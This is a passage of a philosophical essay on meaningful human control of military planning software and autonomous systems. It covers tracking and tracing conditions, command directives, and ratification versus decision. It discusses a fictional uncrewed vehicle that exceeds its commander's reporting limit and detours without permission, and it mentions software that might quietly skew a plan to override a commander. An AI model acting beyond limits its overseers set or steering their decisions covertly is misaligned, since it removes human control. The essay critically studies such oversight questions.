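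As written, the first clause also lets an overridden reason override another. The officer might want to move the fire to an empty ridge, which the rules of engagement permit but the intent doesn't. The intent still overrides the officer's alternative even though the rules of engagement override the intent, so that alternative is rejected because of an aim that nobody may pursue. A designer could fix this by starting with the most distal reason and working inwards, rejecting a reason only if it conflicts with one already accepted.

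The repair doesn't help the family beside the gun. The officer has a moral reason to hold fire and knows more about the house than anyone higher up, but the opposing reason takes priority because it is broader and more distal. A reason's distance from the behaviour doesn't measure its importance. On the road, more distal reasons are often more important because they are mostly laws and the wish to arrive alive, but in a campaign the distal reason may be a timetable.

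Lucy's story is persuasive because the car has detected something she can't see. At the river, the officer with the proximal reason has likewise seen something the joint commander hasn't. The joint commander chose dawn believing the village was empty, and might well accept a delay after hearing about the family. In that case, the officer's doubt is evidence about whether the joint commander still wants the plan carried out, and it was a mistake to count it as a conflict with the intent. In an automated headquarters, software could make that mistake by comparing the officer's objection with a paragraph of text.

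So the rule can let standing aims override doubts that should prevail. But letting every proximal reason win would be dangerous. An officer who wants to shell the village because a friend died there yesterday has a proximal reason too, and the rules of engagement ought to override it. An army could treat reasons to attack and reasons to wait differently. Only distal reasons could authorise force, but a doubt on the day could pause it until someone with authority over the intent had considered the doubt. Pauses also lead to deaths when the guns are firing at soldiers in boats, so the army would have to limit them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for such a policy because they regard the choice of reasons to track as a moral question on which reasonable people may disagree.

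Kozlovski objects to the scale itself, because a system has to measure reasons against each other to find the most proximal one, and there may be no unit for doing so. Reasons could be ordered without a unit, but only if it's clear which of any two is more distant, and time and complexity can give different answers. For example, a standing ban on firing at a particular church is older than yesterday's plan for the crossing but much simpler. An army would probably go by rank, which gives a clear order but doesn't measure how closely a reason influences the guns.

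### Good reasons and actual aims

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp points out that the intentions, plans and norms on the scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes two senses of the word. A *motivating reason* is what someone acts on, which on one influential view is a belief and a desire together. A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers think it is a fact.

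Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it doesn't rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts or about what the facts give them reason to do. An officer might believe that the village is empty, or know about the family but fail to see them as a reason to hold fire. Such mistakes can occur anywhere on the proximity scale, from a campaign plan to the turn of a wheel.

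Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theory behind it, Fischer and Ravizza's, does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, because he wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it. But on their theory he lacks control, because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If tracking meant serving motivating reasons, planning software that acted on a commander's false belief about the village would satisfy the tracking condition.

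This makes it harder to say whose reasons count. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. On these theories, if the family is a reason to hold fire, it is a reason for the officer, the joint commander and the software's designers. A system's response to that reason therefore doesn't show which of them is responsible. One could reject these theories, or return to motivating reasons and justify the tracking condition differently. Veluwenkamp thinks it more plausible that tracking requires only a proper response to the relevant facts and reasons, whoever's reasons they are, and that tracing identifies the responsible person.

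On his reading, the indiscriminate weapon in the unlawful attack case fails by itself to track normative reasons, because it does not respond to the people it will kill. Anyone who adopts this reading must either disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about the case or count the commander's unused capacity to respond as part of the system.

Kozlovski accepts that a car should probably not help its owner take revenge by driving over a neighbour's flower bed. It is much less clear that the car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund, even though the plan is terrible. A car that responded only to good reasons would take away the man's freedom to make a bad decision. Designers therefore need some way to distinguish these cases, perhaps by fixing in advance which moral questions a machine may consider.

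### A lawful order that makes no sense

A commander can also make a terrible plan without breaking the law. Suppose a joint commander wants a brigade to retake a hill by Friday because that day is the first anniversary of its fall to the enemy. Only enemy soldiers are on the hill, so the law permits the attack. The planning software predicts that 40 of the brigade's soldiers will die and that the campaign will gain nothing.

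Under the two-clause rule the assault goes ahead, since the brigade's reluctance conflicts with a more distal reason and no law conflicts with the assault. A system that tracked the joint commander's motivating reasons would also plan the assault, and do it well. A system that tracked normative reasons might rank the assault below every alternative, because an anniversary is far too weak a reason to lose forty lives. But a lawful order can itself be a good reason to act, because neighbouring brigades rely on each other to follow it, and people disagree about how much weight that has when the order is foolish. The gambler's case suggests leaving the joint commander free to be wrong, although the gambler is risking only money.

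Much of the disagreement disappears if normative reasons determine what the system tells the joint commander, and the joint commander's actual aims determine what it does within the law. The predicted deaths and the lack of any military gain count against the order, so the staff should present them even if nobody asks. If the joint commander has understood them and still insists, the system should plan the assault. Software that quietly made the hill look impossible to take might save 40 lives, but it would do so by taking control of the decision away from the joint commander.

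### Command through intent and directives

Some writers on military AI prefer to speak of command rather than control. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, begins with the speed at which machines operate. A person can't follow a cyber defence that reacts faster than thought, and will stop paying attention to an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing empty ocean. She proposes that commanders authorise the behaviour of such machines beforehand in an *advance control directive*. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

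The commander first works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones until a person can follow each choice. The directive then sets out the missions and conditions the commander authorises, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised. During the operation, the machine compares the situation with the scenarios in the directive, takes the actions the directive allows and keeps a record for later review.

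Devitt thinks a commander can be responsible for the results only if they had the relevant information and nobody coerced or manipulated them. She also draws on medicine, where a directive carries more legal weight after sustained discussion with experts than after a single conversation.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base the same phrase on *mission command*, in which commanders state a mission's purpose and acceptable risk and let subordinates work out how to accomplish it. They follow Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do. Devitt's machine acts within limits that people have worked out in detail, whereas a machine under mission command would receive a mission and could divide it into parts and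 delegate them to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues offer command as a replacement for meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required anyone to watch the machine, and on their account a machine that follows a commander's intent while out of contact is already tracking a distal reason. Hepworth and colleagues mainly add a practical way to turn distal reasons into instructions, and reporting limits that return certain choices to the commander. These additions help with a problem Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had noticed, which is that people may seem to be in control because a machine follows their general plans, even though they don't understand how it does so. A commander who has tested a directive in simulation has a better idea of what they are authorising.

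In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one with partial cover. The commander tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The only detour that would keep the vehicle hidden adds 7%, and its message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

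Hepworth and colleagues see this as the kind of initiative expected of a human subordinate. The vehicle's behaviour also fits the two-clause rule, because the 5% limit is more proximal than the aim of saving the soldier and gives way to it. But the commander had set the limit to keep that choice. The vehicle was already on the detour when the message arrived, so the approval came too late to settle whether it should set out.

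The example would be harder if the detour led through a street full of refugees while enemy drones were searching for the vehicle. The commander had asked the vehicle to save a life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and hadn't mentioned refugees because there were none on the chosen route. A human driver would probably know that the commander cared about them. Mission command depends on a lot of unwritten shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured the machine's side of it. An earlier analyst had answered "yes and no" to whether machines can work from a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues still change that answer to "yes", partly on the basis of their own fictional example.

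Devitt is more cautious about how much people can settle in advance. Advance care directives have been somewhat useful, for instance for patients with dementia, but she cites extensive evidence that they fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and discussing every possibility in enough depth is extremely hard. War is similarly unpredictable, and she notes that a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War.

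She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't depart from what the commander authorised. This is an advantage only while the directive fits the situation. Unlike the machine, a relative at a hospital bedside can see that the patient wrote the directive with a different illness in mind.

Directives could also help with the officer's doubt at the river. Hepworth and colleagues intend their approach for all military uses of AI, which would include planning software. A joint commander could require the software to prompt for a new check on any village that nobody has confirmed empty in the past 24 hours, and could authorise the approving officer to pause the fire plan if there are signs of civilians. The joint commander's own distal reasons would then support the officer's doubt.

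A directive doesn't change when the commander changes their mind. If truce talks begin an hour after the machine loses contact, it will keep acting on the reasons the commander had when signing. The directive could expire after a certain time or outside certain conditions, but the machine would then need something safe to do. A surveillance boat can usually stop and wait for new orders, but a vehicle carrying a bleeding soldier can't, so the commander has to decide before it leaves what it may do without permission.

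## The tracing condition: someone must understand and answer

A commander needs to know how a vehicle behaves to decide sensibly beforehand what it may do without permission. They also need to realise that others will hold them responsible for what it does. The tracing condition requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand both, but that person doesn't have to be the commander.

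### Owning the process behind a decision

Guidance control requires a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Responsiveness alone isn't enough, because a manipulator could produce it. If someone secretly implanted a new way of weighing risks in an officer, it might respond to reasons very well, but the officer's orders would come from a process somebody else chose. According to *Taking Responsibility and the Manipulation Problem*, Fischer and Ravizza explicitly meant the ownership requirement to deal with manipulation.

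A process becomes a person's own when they *take responsibility* for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise what this involves:

- The person sees that their decisions have effects in the world.
- The person sees that others may react to them morally, for example with blame or gratitude, because of those effects.
- Both beliefs rest in an appropriate way on the person's evidence.

In *Free Will Revolution Continued*, Fischer describes people acquiring these beliefs gradually, through moral education. They take responsibility for a type of process and don't have to do so again for each action. An officer who accepts their snap judgements as their own can't disown one because it turned out badly.

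Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result, and can't blame the coin. The coin doesn't respond to reasons, but the person chose to rely on it knowing that it was random.

Suppose a commander relies on software to rank three plans, but the scoring module has crashed, so the software lists them alphabetically. The commander signs the top plan, believing it scored best. The order is as unrelated to the plans' merits as a coin toss, but the commander never chose to rely on an arbitrary order. How responsible they are for the result depends on what they knew, or should have found out, about the software.

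Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast the coin toss with brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging, where a person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not their own. Nudging is the most likely of these in a headquarters. A designer who wanted commanders to favour speed could show the fastest plan first, in green, and put the others two clicks away. Commanders would then tend to act on the designer's preference without noticing it. A commander who knew about the layout and kept using it would be more like the person in the coin-toss case.

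### The drunk driver's earlier choice

The word "tracing" comes from a different part of the theory. For example, a driver who is too drunk to control the car hits a pedestrian. At that moment the driver lacks the capacities that responsibility requires, but they chose to drink knowing they would be driving, so their responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had put a drug in the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

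Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention the philosopher Frances Kamm's treatment of a dilemma in which a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner for execution, and will have all the prisoners shot if he refuses. Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the threat and left Jim only tragic options. Someone who gives a commander three bad plans plays a similar role to a lesser degree, usually without malice. Unlike Jim, though, commanders can normally send the plans back.

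Fischer and Ravizza distinguish ownership, which is about whose process produced the act, from tracing, which is about when the person had control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two under the name "tracing". Their condition is closer to ownership, since it requires somebody to have an adequate understanding and doesn't mention an earlier moment of choice. The drunk driver example still matters to their account, because commanders often depend on choices that they or others made long before.

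### The pilot and the duty to check

The drunk driver makes both the earlier choice and the later mistake, and the car has no intelligence of its own. To extend the idea to many people and to intelligent machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example that van den Hoven discussed in 1998. Modern aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that make them swerve and coordinate with nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but they can override it if they have good reason, for instance when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs.

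Suppose a pilot ought to avoid a collision but finds, too late to do anything about it, that the system won't let them. Van den Hoven argued that before pilots enter a working environment, they have a duty to check, or have someone check for them, whether it will allow them to do what they ought to do. If this pilot could have checked and didn't, their responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure.

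Pilots also depend on engineers, mechanics and inspectors whose work they can't repeat. A pilot who made every reasonable check may not be responsible for the collision. Responsibility may then trace back to others, such as designers who didn't properly understand the system. Designers therefore also have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

A commander could do much of this check in an afternoon. They could ask the software for a fire plan near a village, change the population estimate from zero to 200 and see whether the plan changes. They could find out how old an estimate can get before the software flags it, and practise stopping a plan that has already reached the guns. If the software doesn't record the age of its estimates, the commander can't complete the check, and the designers have failed in their duty. An officer who takes over a brigade in the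 middle of a battle won't have time for the check, so someone else must already have done it and recorded the results.

### Both clauses in one person

The published condition has two clauses. At least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must:

- (a) understand, or be in the position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it; and
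- (b) understand, or be in the position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to satisfy both clauses. If U(x) means "x satisfies the clause about the system" and R(x) means "x satisfies the clause about responsibility", the condition is ∃x (U(x) ∧ R(x)). The weaker formula ∃x U(x) ∧ ∃x R(x) would also be true if one person understood the system and a different person accepted responsibility.

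Only the weaker formula is true in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overrate it. The same could happen with planning software. Suppose a tool uses aerial pictures to estimate how many people are in a village, and its programmers know that it undercounts at night. They record this in a technical annex and assume that the commander will decide when fire is acceptable. The commander accepts this role but left a two-day course believing that the count is equally accurate at any hour. At three in the morning, the tool reports that a village is empty, and the commander orders howitzer fire that kills a family there.

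The programmers can say that they documented the fault and ordered nothing. The commander can say that they asked whether anyone was there and got a clear answer. Both excuses are fair, and together they leave nobody to answer for the deaths.

An army could fix this in two ways, both proposed by writers on autonomous weapons. Saxon wants commanders to receive appropriate training, and Leveringhaus wants programmers to become aware of their own moral responsibility. Either fix would satisfy the two clauses, but they would take effect at different times. At three in the morning, a trained commander would send a patrol to look. A conscientious programmer could do nothing that night, but might have designed the tool to give no count after dark.

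In 2018 an automated car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and people asked whether the test driver, the engineers, the legislators or the company should answer for it. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming the driver or an engineer would not achieve tracing. The responsible person needs relevant training, and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act on their responsibility. Without that last requirement, a junior technician who understood the software perfectly and expected to be blamed could satisfy both clauses of the tracing condition, even if nobody ever listened to them. *Responsibility beyond Control* similarly distinguishes people who take responsibility for a future task from people to whom others merely attribute it.

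### What a general would have to know

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, described what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report six things:

1. The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be in the area.
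2. Whether the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law in that particular battlespace.
3. Whether the mission or the expected circumstances call for closer human supervision.
4. Whether the general or the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately.
5. How robust the software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over.
6. How well trained the operators or monitors are, technically, operationally and in the laws of war.

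Saxon expected such weapons to place more demands on the general's "already taxed mental capacity". Everything on Saxon's list falls under the clause about understanding the system, but little of it concerns the machine alone. A general who learned last month that the weapon could tell soldiers from civilians in open desert would have to check again before using it in a town, or after half the trained operators had gone on leave.

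Generals have staffs for this work. A gunnery officer can report on accuracy and a lawyer on the law, and the general needs their conclusions more than their calculations. But the split between programmers and commanders can recur inside a staff. The lawyer might approve the weapon on the assumption that it identifies vehicles reliably, while a cyber specialist knows that the enemy can feed it false signals. If nobody puts these two facts together for the general, the staff approves the weapon despite having the information it needs to reject it.

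A strict legal duty doesn't guarantee that commanders satisfy the clause about responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several writers, including Saxon, who argue that people may feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions as they depend more on computers to make them. If commanders have had too little training and experience with a system to feel that its actions are theirs, the system may be outside meaningful human control.

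This is the main reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Roorda's claim that proper targeting procedures are sufficient. Roorda adds that responsibility is also clear when commanders ignore the procedures and send a weapon where it can't behave as they intend, because that decision is conscious and culpable. But a commander might follow every step and still misjudge the weapon because they lacked the training to answer questions like Saxon's. They would then have neither control over the weapon nor a guilty mind.

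Asaro would prevent this by requiring a human to decide near the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him about the robots of 2018, which they thought could not follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt to a changing battlefield. Such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. But they reject closeness in time as a general requirement. An operator who doesn't understand the machine fails the tracing condition, even if he approves each attack as Asaro requires. A planner who tested the weapon thoroughly the week before may meet the condition without being there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control, given better technology, better institutions and the right restrictions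 on use.

Asaro has a good point that an early decision can't take every relevant fact into account. A planner can know a week ahead how a weapon treats buses, but not whether a bus will arrive. On the 2018 account, the weapon would have to respond to the bus as the planner would want, so the case for deciding early is only as strong as the weapon's tracking.

### When nobody could have foreseen the outcome

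An earlier choice can make someone responsible only if they could have roughly foreseen its consequences. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many apparent cases of tracing fail this test. If so, theorists would have to give up tracing, revise their account of what someone must know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Vargas's best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 decides that girls like rude boys and makes himself rude. He succeeds so well that, as a middle-aged manager, he lays off long-serving employees in a degrading way without noticing anything wrong. Jeff seems blameworthy for this. Vargas assumes that Jeff is by then too insensitive to control his behaviour, so the blame has to trace back to his decision at 15. But no 15-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition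 on Moral Responsibility*, notes that such cases are hard because the later behaviour comes from a habit or character trait. Tracing is easier to apply to a student who deliberately goes to a party the night before a test and then can't answer the questions.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, doubt that Jeff has lost control, since even a very rude man can usually do better. But if he has, they say, Vargas described the outcome too narrowly. Jeff could have foreseen that if he became rude he would some day treat people badly, and that is enough to make him responsible, though he couldn't have foreseen that he would lay off these people on this day. A drunk is likewise responsible for what they do that night without having known the details beforehand.

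Suppose that a commander accepted a fire-planning tool in March after a short demonstration. By November the brigade is fighting for its life, and the commander signs so many plans an hour that they can't look into any of them. One of the plans sends shells onto a camp of displaced families that isn't on the tool's map. If we assume that the commander could not have discovered the camp that night, any responsibility they have must trace back to March. Vargas would ask what they could have foreseen then, and the answer depends on how we describe the outcome:

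| Description | Could the commander have foreseen it in March? |
|---|---|
| The tool misses this camp on this night | No |
| The map falls behind, and the tool directs fire at people who have arrived since the last survey | Yes, by asking how often anyone updates the map |
| People die because of a planning mistake | Yes, with any tool and any staff |

The middle description makes the best case for holding the commander responsible. The last one would be true whatever the commander had accepted, so if it were enough, every officer who approved a planning method would be responsible for every death it led to. Fischer and Tognazzini don't say in general how broad a description can be. In a headquarters, a reasonable limit is that the description should have given the commander a reason to act differently in March. The middle description would have, because the commander could have asked for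 weekly surveys or banned the tool in areas with refugees.

Fischer and Tognazzini's replies to two of Vargas's other cases also apply to commanders. Paulina freezes with fear when an alligator moves towards her small son in a Florida park, and it takes him. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible at all if she really couldn't move. But if she is, they would trace her responsibility to her negligence in not finding out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. A commander who never asked about the map was negligent in the same way, and also failed in van den Hoven's duty to check. In the other case, Ruben often throws his niece in the air, and one day he drops her. He couldn't have known that he would drop her then, but he knew, or should have known, that he might. Likewise, a commander who routinely signs plans in seconds knows that this risks approving a bad one.

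This reply doesn't cover every outcome. If a software update in August caused the tool to drop new camps from its map, no question asked in March would have revealed the fault. The commander's responsibility may then trace to their failure to ask about the update, if they knew of it and had time to ask. Otherwise the update's designers or approvers may have to answer, and if they tested it properly, perhaps nobody will. In that last case Vargas's third option is right, though it may be unwelcome after a disaster.

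Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, objects that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to the case of Jeff depends on a decision made at an identifiable time. In his example, a schoolboy called Greg copies the rude manners of popular classmates without ever deciding to. He outgrows the rudeness but keeps a deep indifference to anyone he considers beneath him, and years later he recommends needless job cuts to earn a slightly bigger bonus. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this.

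Commanders could come to rely on software in much the same way. A careful officer checks every plan against the map for the first month. After fifty good plans they check one in five, and by autumn they read only the summaries. They never decided to stop checking, and each reduction seemed sensible at the time. Shabo suggests that we might drop the foreseeability requirement when character forms slowly, so that people could be responsible for the cumulative effect of what they freely did over the years, but he isn't sure this will work.

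An army would be harsh to punish people by this rule, and it probably doesn't need to. Greg had nobody to tell him what he was becoming, but an army can warn its officers that people tend to stop checking software that is usually right. After that warning, an officer can foresee the danger even if they can't say when it began. The army could also require commanders to repeat their check of the software every few months, so that each has a set time to notice how much they have stopped doing.

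Some philosophers think that responsibility doesn't need tracing. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of someone like the drunk driver. According to Shabo, Andrew Khoury denies that people are blameworthy for the consequences of their actions. Two commanders who accepted the same tool equally carelessly would then be equally to blame, even if only one of them later shelled a camp. That seems fair to the unlucky commander, and it would let an army discipline carelessness before anyone died. But most people who worry about responsibility gaps would want someone to be to blame for the deaths themselves, and on Khoury's view people are to blame only for the carelessness behind them.

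### "In the position to understand"

The published condition is easier to satisfy than it first appears, because each clause accepts someone who is merely "in the position to understand". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own example of a gap involves a split between programmers and overconfident commanders. If the technical annex was on a shelf in the commanders' headquarters, one could say that they were in a position to understand the weapon. They already accepted responsibility for its use, so they would satisfy both clauses, and the example would no longer show a gap.

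They can't have meant that, since they attribute the commanders' mistake to insufficient training or experience. To be in a position to understand a document, an officer needs the time, the training and some reason to look at it, as well as access. If a 600-page manual reaches headquarters four hours before an attack, nobody there is in a position to understand what it contains.

Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and colleagues that supports a demanding reading. Herbert, who is in charge of hiring, rejects an applicant on an accredited system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he can't see how it reaches its recommendations. Baum and colleagues hold that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, meaning that he isn't a fair target of blame, because he knew he was rejecting an applicant but was not in a position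 to know he was discriminating against her. A commander with an accredited tool may similarly know that they are approving a fire plan but have no way of knowing that they are shelling a camp.

One reason not to require actual understanding is that a general who threw the manual away unread to avoid bad news could then use ignorance as an excuse. The looser wording also covers people who understand a system but reject responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza's *Replies* (2000) responds to Alfred Mele's example of Phil, a philosopher who comes to think that moral responsibility is a useful myth. A commander might similarly believe that nobody is to blame for what software does, but would still be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them.

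On this account, explainability (being able to find out why software produced a particular output) is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A commander who knows from trials that a tool undercounts people at night can allow for the error without knowing what causes it. And the programmers in the example of the gap might be able to explain every output and still feel no responsibility for how anyone uses the tool. Explanations are only one way for users to find a system's limits. Kozlovski says that the framework deliberately leaves open whether understanding a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic.

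How strictly to read the phrase depends on what tracing is for. If it is for deciding whom to blame after a disaster, it can be enough that someone could and should have known. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing is also meant to ensure that the chain always includes people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A commander who could have known about the undercount but didn't will order the howitzers to fire just as confidently as one who could never have known. To prevent the deaths, someone has to know about the fault before the order goes out and be able to stop the order.

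## Whether the two conditions separate ratification from decision

The person who knows about a fault and can stop the order need not be the one who signs it. We need to know how deciding differs from ratifying before we can say whether tracking and tracing can distinguish a commander who studies the plans from one who signs them unread. Lawyers had already worked out a good deal about ratification long before people began to worry about software.

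### Ratification in the law of agency

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. If an agent makes a deal without authority, the principal (the person the agent claimed to represent) can accept it afterwards. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law, defines this ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". A ratified act has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

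DeMott, the Reporter (in effect the lead drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, explains in *Ratification* that ratifying an act requires more specific consent than much of agency law does. A principal can authorise an agent beforehand in very general terms, but can't ratify an unauthorised act without knowing the material facts and exactly what they are accepting. In one case DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking it. The court refused to assume that he had, because he had signed nothing stating that accepting the fund's money would have that effect. A commander's signature on a folder of forty plans raises a similar doubt about exactly what the commander agreed to.

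Section 4.06 of the Restatement covers principals who ratify an act without knowing all the facts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Servs* (2018), a man who had received an unwanted text message about payday loans sued the lenders and marketing companies behind the campaign. One marketing company had an agency relationship with the firm that sent the message, but the court held that it had not ratified the firm's conduct, because it didn't know the firm was breaking the law and knew of nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The law firm Montgomery McCracken (2018) quotes the exception, which binds a principal who ratifies "with awareness that such knowledge was lacking". Principals who ignore facts that call for inquiry also take the risk of being wrong, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

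By analogy, a commander who suspects that the population estimate is out of date and signs anyway has ratified the plan, including the estimate. The same is true of a commander who read a report of smoke from a chimney in the village and didn't follow it up. Under the rule for principals, the approval would not bind a commander who had no reason to doubt the estimate. But the analogy is limited because legal ratification comes after the act, when a court can still release the principal from a contract. A commander approves an order before anyone carries it out, and the shelling can't be undone afterwards.

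In law, ratification is itself a kind of decision. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve" the agent's acts, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A commander who signs a plan without reading it does not meet even that standard. But knowledge can't be the whole difference between ratifying and deciding, since a commander could know every fact in a plan and still sign it only because it ranked first.

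### Which question the commander settles

Philosophers often describe deciding as settling what to do. Coffman (2022), in *Unsettledness and the intentionality of practical decisions*, takes a decision to be a momentary mental act of forming an intention, preceded by a felt unsettledness about what to do. If a commander opens the folder and the top plan already seems to be the one to carry out, the commander has nothing left to settle.

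Coffman also argues, against Alfred Mele, that a person who decides must already have an intention that helps make the deciding intentional. If that is right, it matters whether the commander set out to choose or only to finish the paperwork. One officer may sign a page intending to choose a way across the river, while another signs the same page intending to clear the folder before the next briefing.

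*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, separates two questions a person can ask about their own future. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks at evidence, such as her opponent's record, and forms a belief. If she asks whether to lose on purpose, she considers what losing would achieve. The paper distinguishes these questions by the reasons that bear on them, not by their grammar.

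The same test applies to a commander's reasons. "The software was right about 97 of the last 100 plans" is evidence that this plan is sound, and therefore a reason to sign it. It is not a reason to cross at the ford instead of the bridge. A commander who signs because of the record has weighed something and settled whether to trust the software, but hasn't settled where to cross. Deciding and ratifying are therefore relative to a question:

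- A commander *decides* a question if their own weighing of the reasons for and against the possible answers settles it. Had the weighing come out differently, they would have given a different order.
- A commander *ratifies* an answer if they give it authority after something other than their own weighing has settled it.

A single signature can reflect both a decision and a ratification. A commander who chose the criteria on Monday and signs the resulting plan unread on Thursday decided the criteria and ratified the plan. Whether the commander "decided" therefore depends on whether we mean the criteria or the plan.

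### Why both conditions can hold without a decision

With the distinction in this form, the argument against using tracking and tracing as a test for command decisions is short:

1. Tracking belongs to the whole system, so it makes no difference which part stops a bad order.
2. Tracing needs only one suitable human, anywhere in design or use.
3. Both conditions can therefore hold while the commander approves without weighing.
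4. So the conditions as published do not separate ratification from decision.

Suppose a major runs a brigade's planning cell. She has tested the software for months, corrects for its undercount at night and accepts that others will blame her if it fails. Her cell holds back nearly all the bad plans, and the commander signs whatever it sends up. A second headquarters is identical except that its commander weighs every plan. In both, the system tracks the relevant reasons and the major satisfies both clauses of the tracing condition, so the two conditions alone can't distinguish a commander who decides from one who only ratifies.

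A careful commander would usually catch a few more bad orders than one who signs plans unread, so an army could set its reliability threshold high enough that only the careful commander's headquarters passed. But with a better sensor, the other headquarters would also pass, even though its commander still wouldn't be reading the plans.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the two conditions necessary, so they could add a third without contradicting themselves. But in practice they treat a system as under meaningful human control once both hold, as with the commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon.

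A commander can also decide without having control. Suppose a commander argues with the staff for two hours, weighs time against casualties, and picks the slowest plan because it keeps artillery fire away from the village. But the map of where people live is from the spring, and the families have since moved to a wood that the plan fires into. One outdated map wouldn't prove that tracking had failed, but a map that nobody ever updates would, because the headquarters would miss people whenever they moved, however long the commander deliberated.

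| | Both conditions hold | At least one condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The commander decides | A commander compares three crossing plans, questions the estimate for the village and moves the artillery. The planning cell updates its maps daily and knows the software's limits. | A commander spends two hours choosing the plan that best spares the village, using a map that nobody has updated since the families left. |
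| The commander ratifies | A commander signs every plan that the major's planning cell sends up, and reads none of them. | A night duty officer in command signs unread fire plans from a tool that undercounts people after dark. The programmers know about the fault and the officer accepts responsibility, but nobody does both. |

An inspector who checked only the two conditions would pass the commander who reads nothing and fail the one who worked for two hours from an old map. That result is sensible if the aim is to protect the families, but it doesn't show that the first commander made a decision and the second didn't.

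### Two headquarters with the same record

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Two headquarters, one in the north and one in the south, each produce ten orders that face a defeating reason:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Bad orders that the machine stops | 9 | 5 |
| Bad orders that reach the commander | 1 | 5 |
| Bad orders that the commander stops | 0 | 4 |
| Total that the headquarters stops | 9 | 9 |

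The probability of stopping an order with a defeating reason, s, is 0.9 in both the north and the south. If both also let sound orders through equally often, they track equally well. Each commander's contribution is s minus the value s would have if that commander signed everything. In the north that is 0.9 − 0.9, or 0. In the south it is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, so the commander's review stops four more of every ten bad orders.

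The measure usefully shows how much difference a commander made, but it doesn't show directly who weighed the orders. A southern commander who refused 80% of all orders at random would also stop four bad orders out of five, on average, along with 80% of the sound ones. The northern commander received only one bad order. Someone who carefully catches four in five would miss a single bad order one time in five, so a zero could belong to a careful officer with a very good machine. A commander can also weigh a case properly without changing the outcome.

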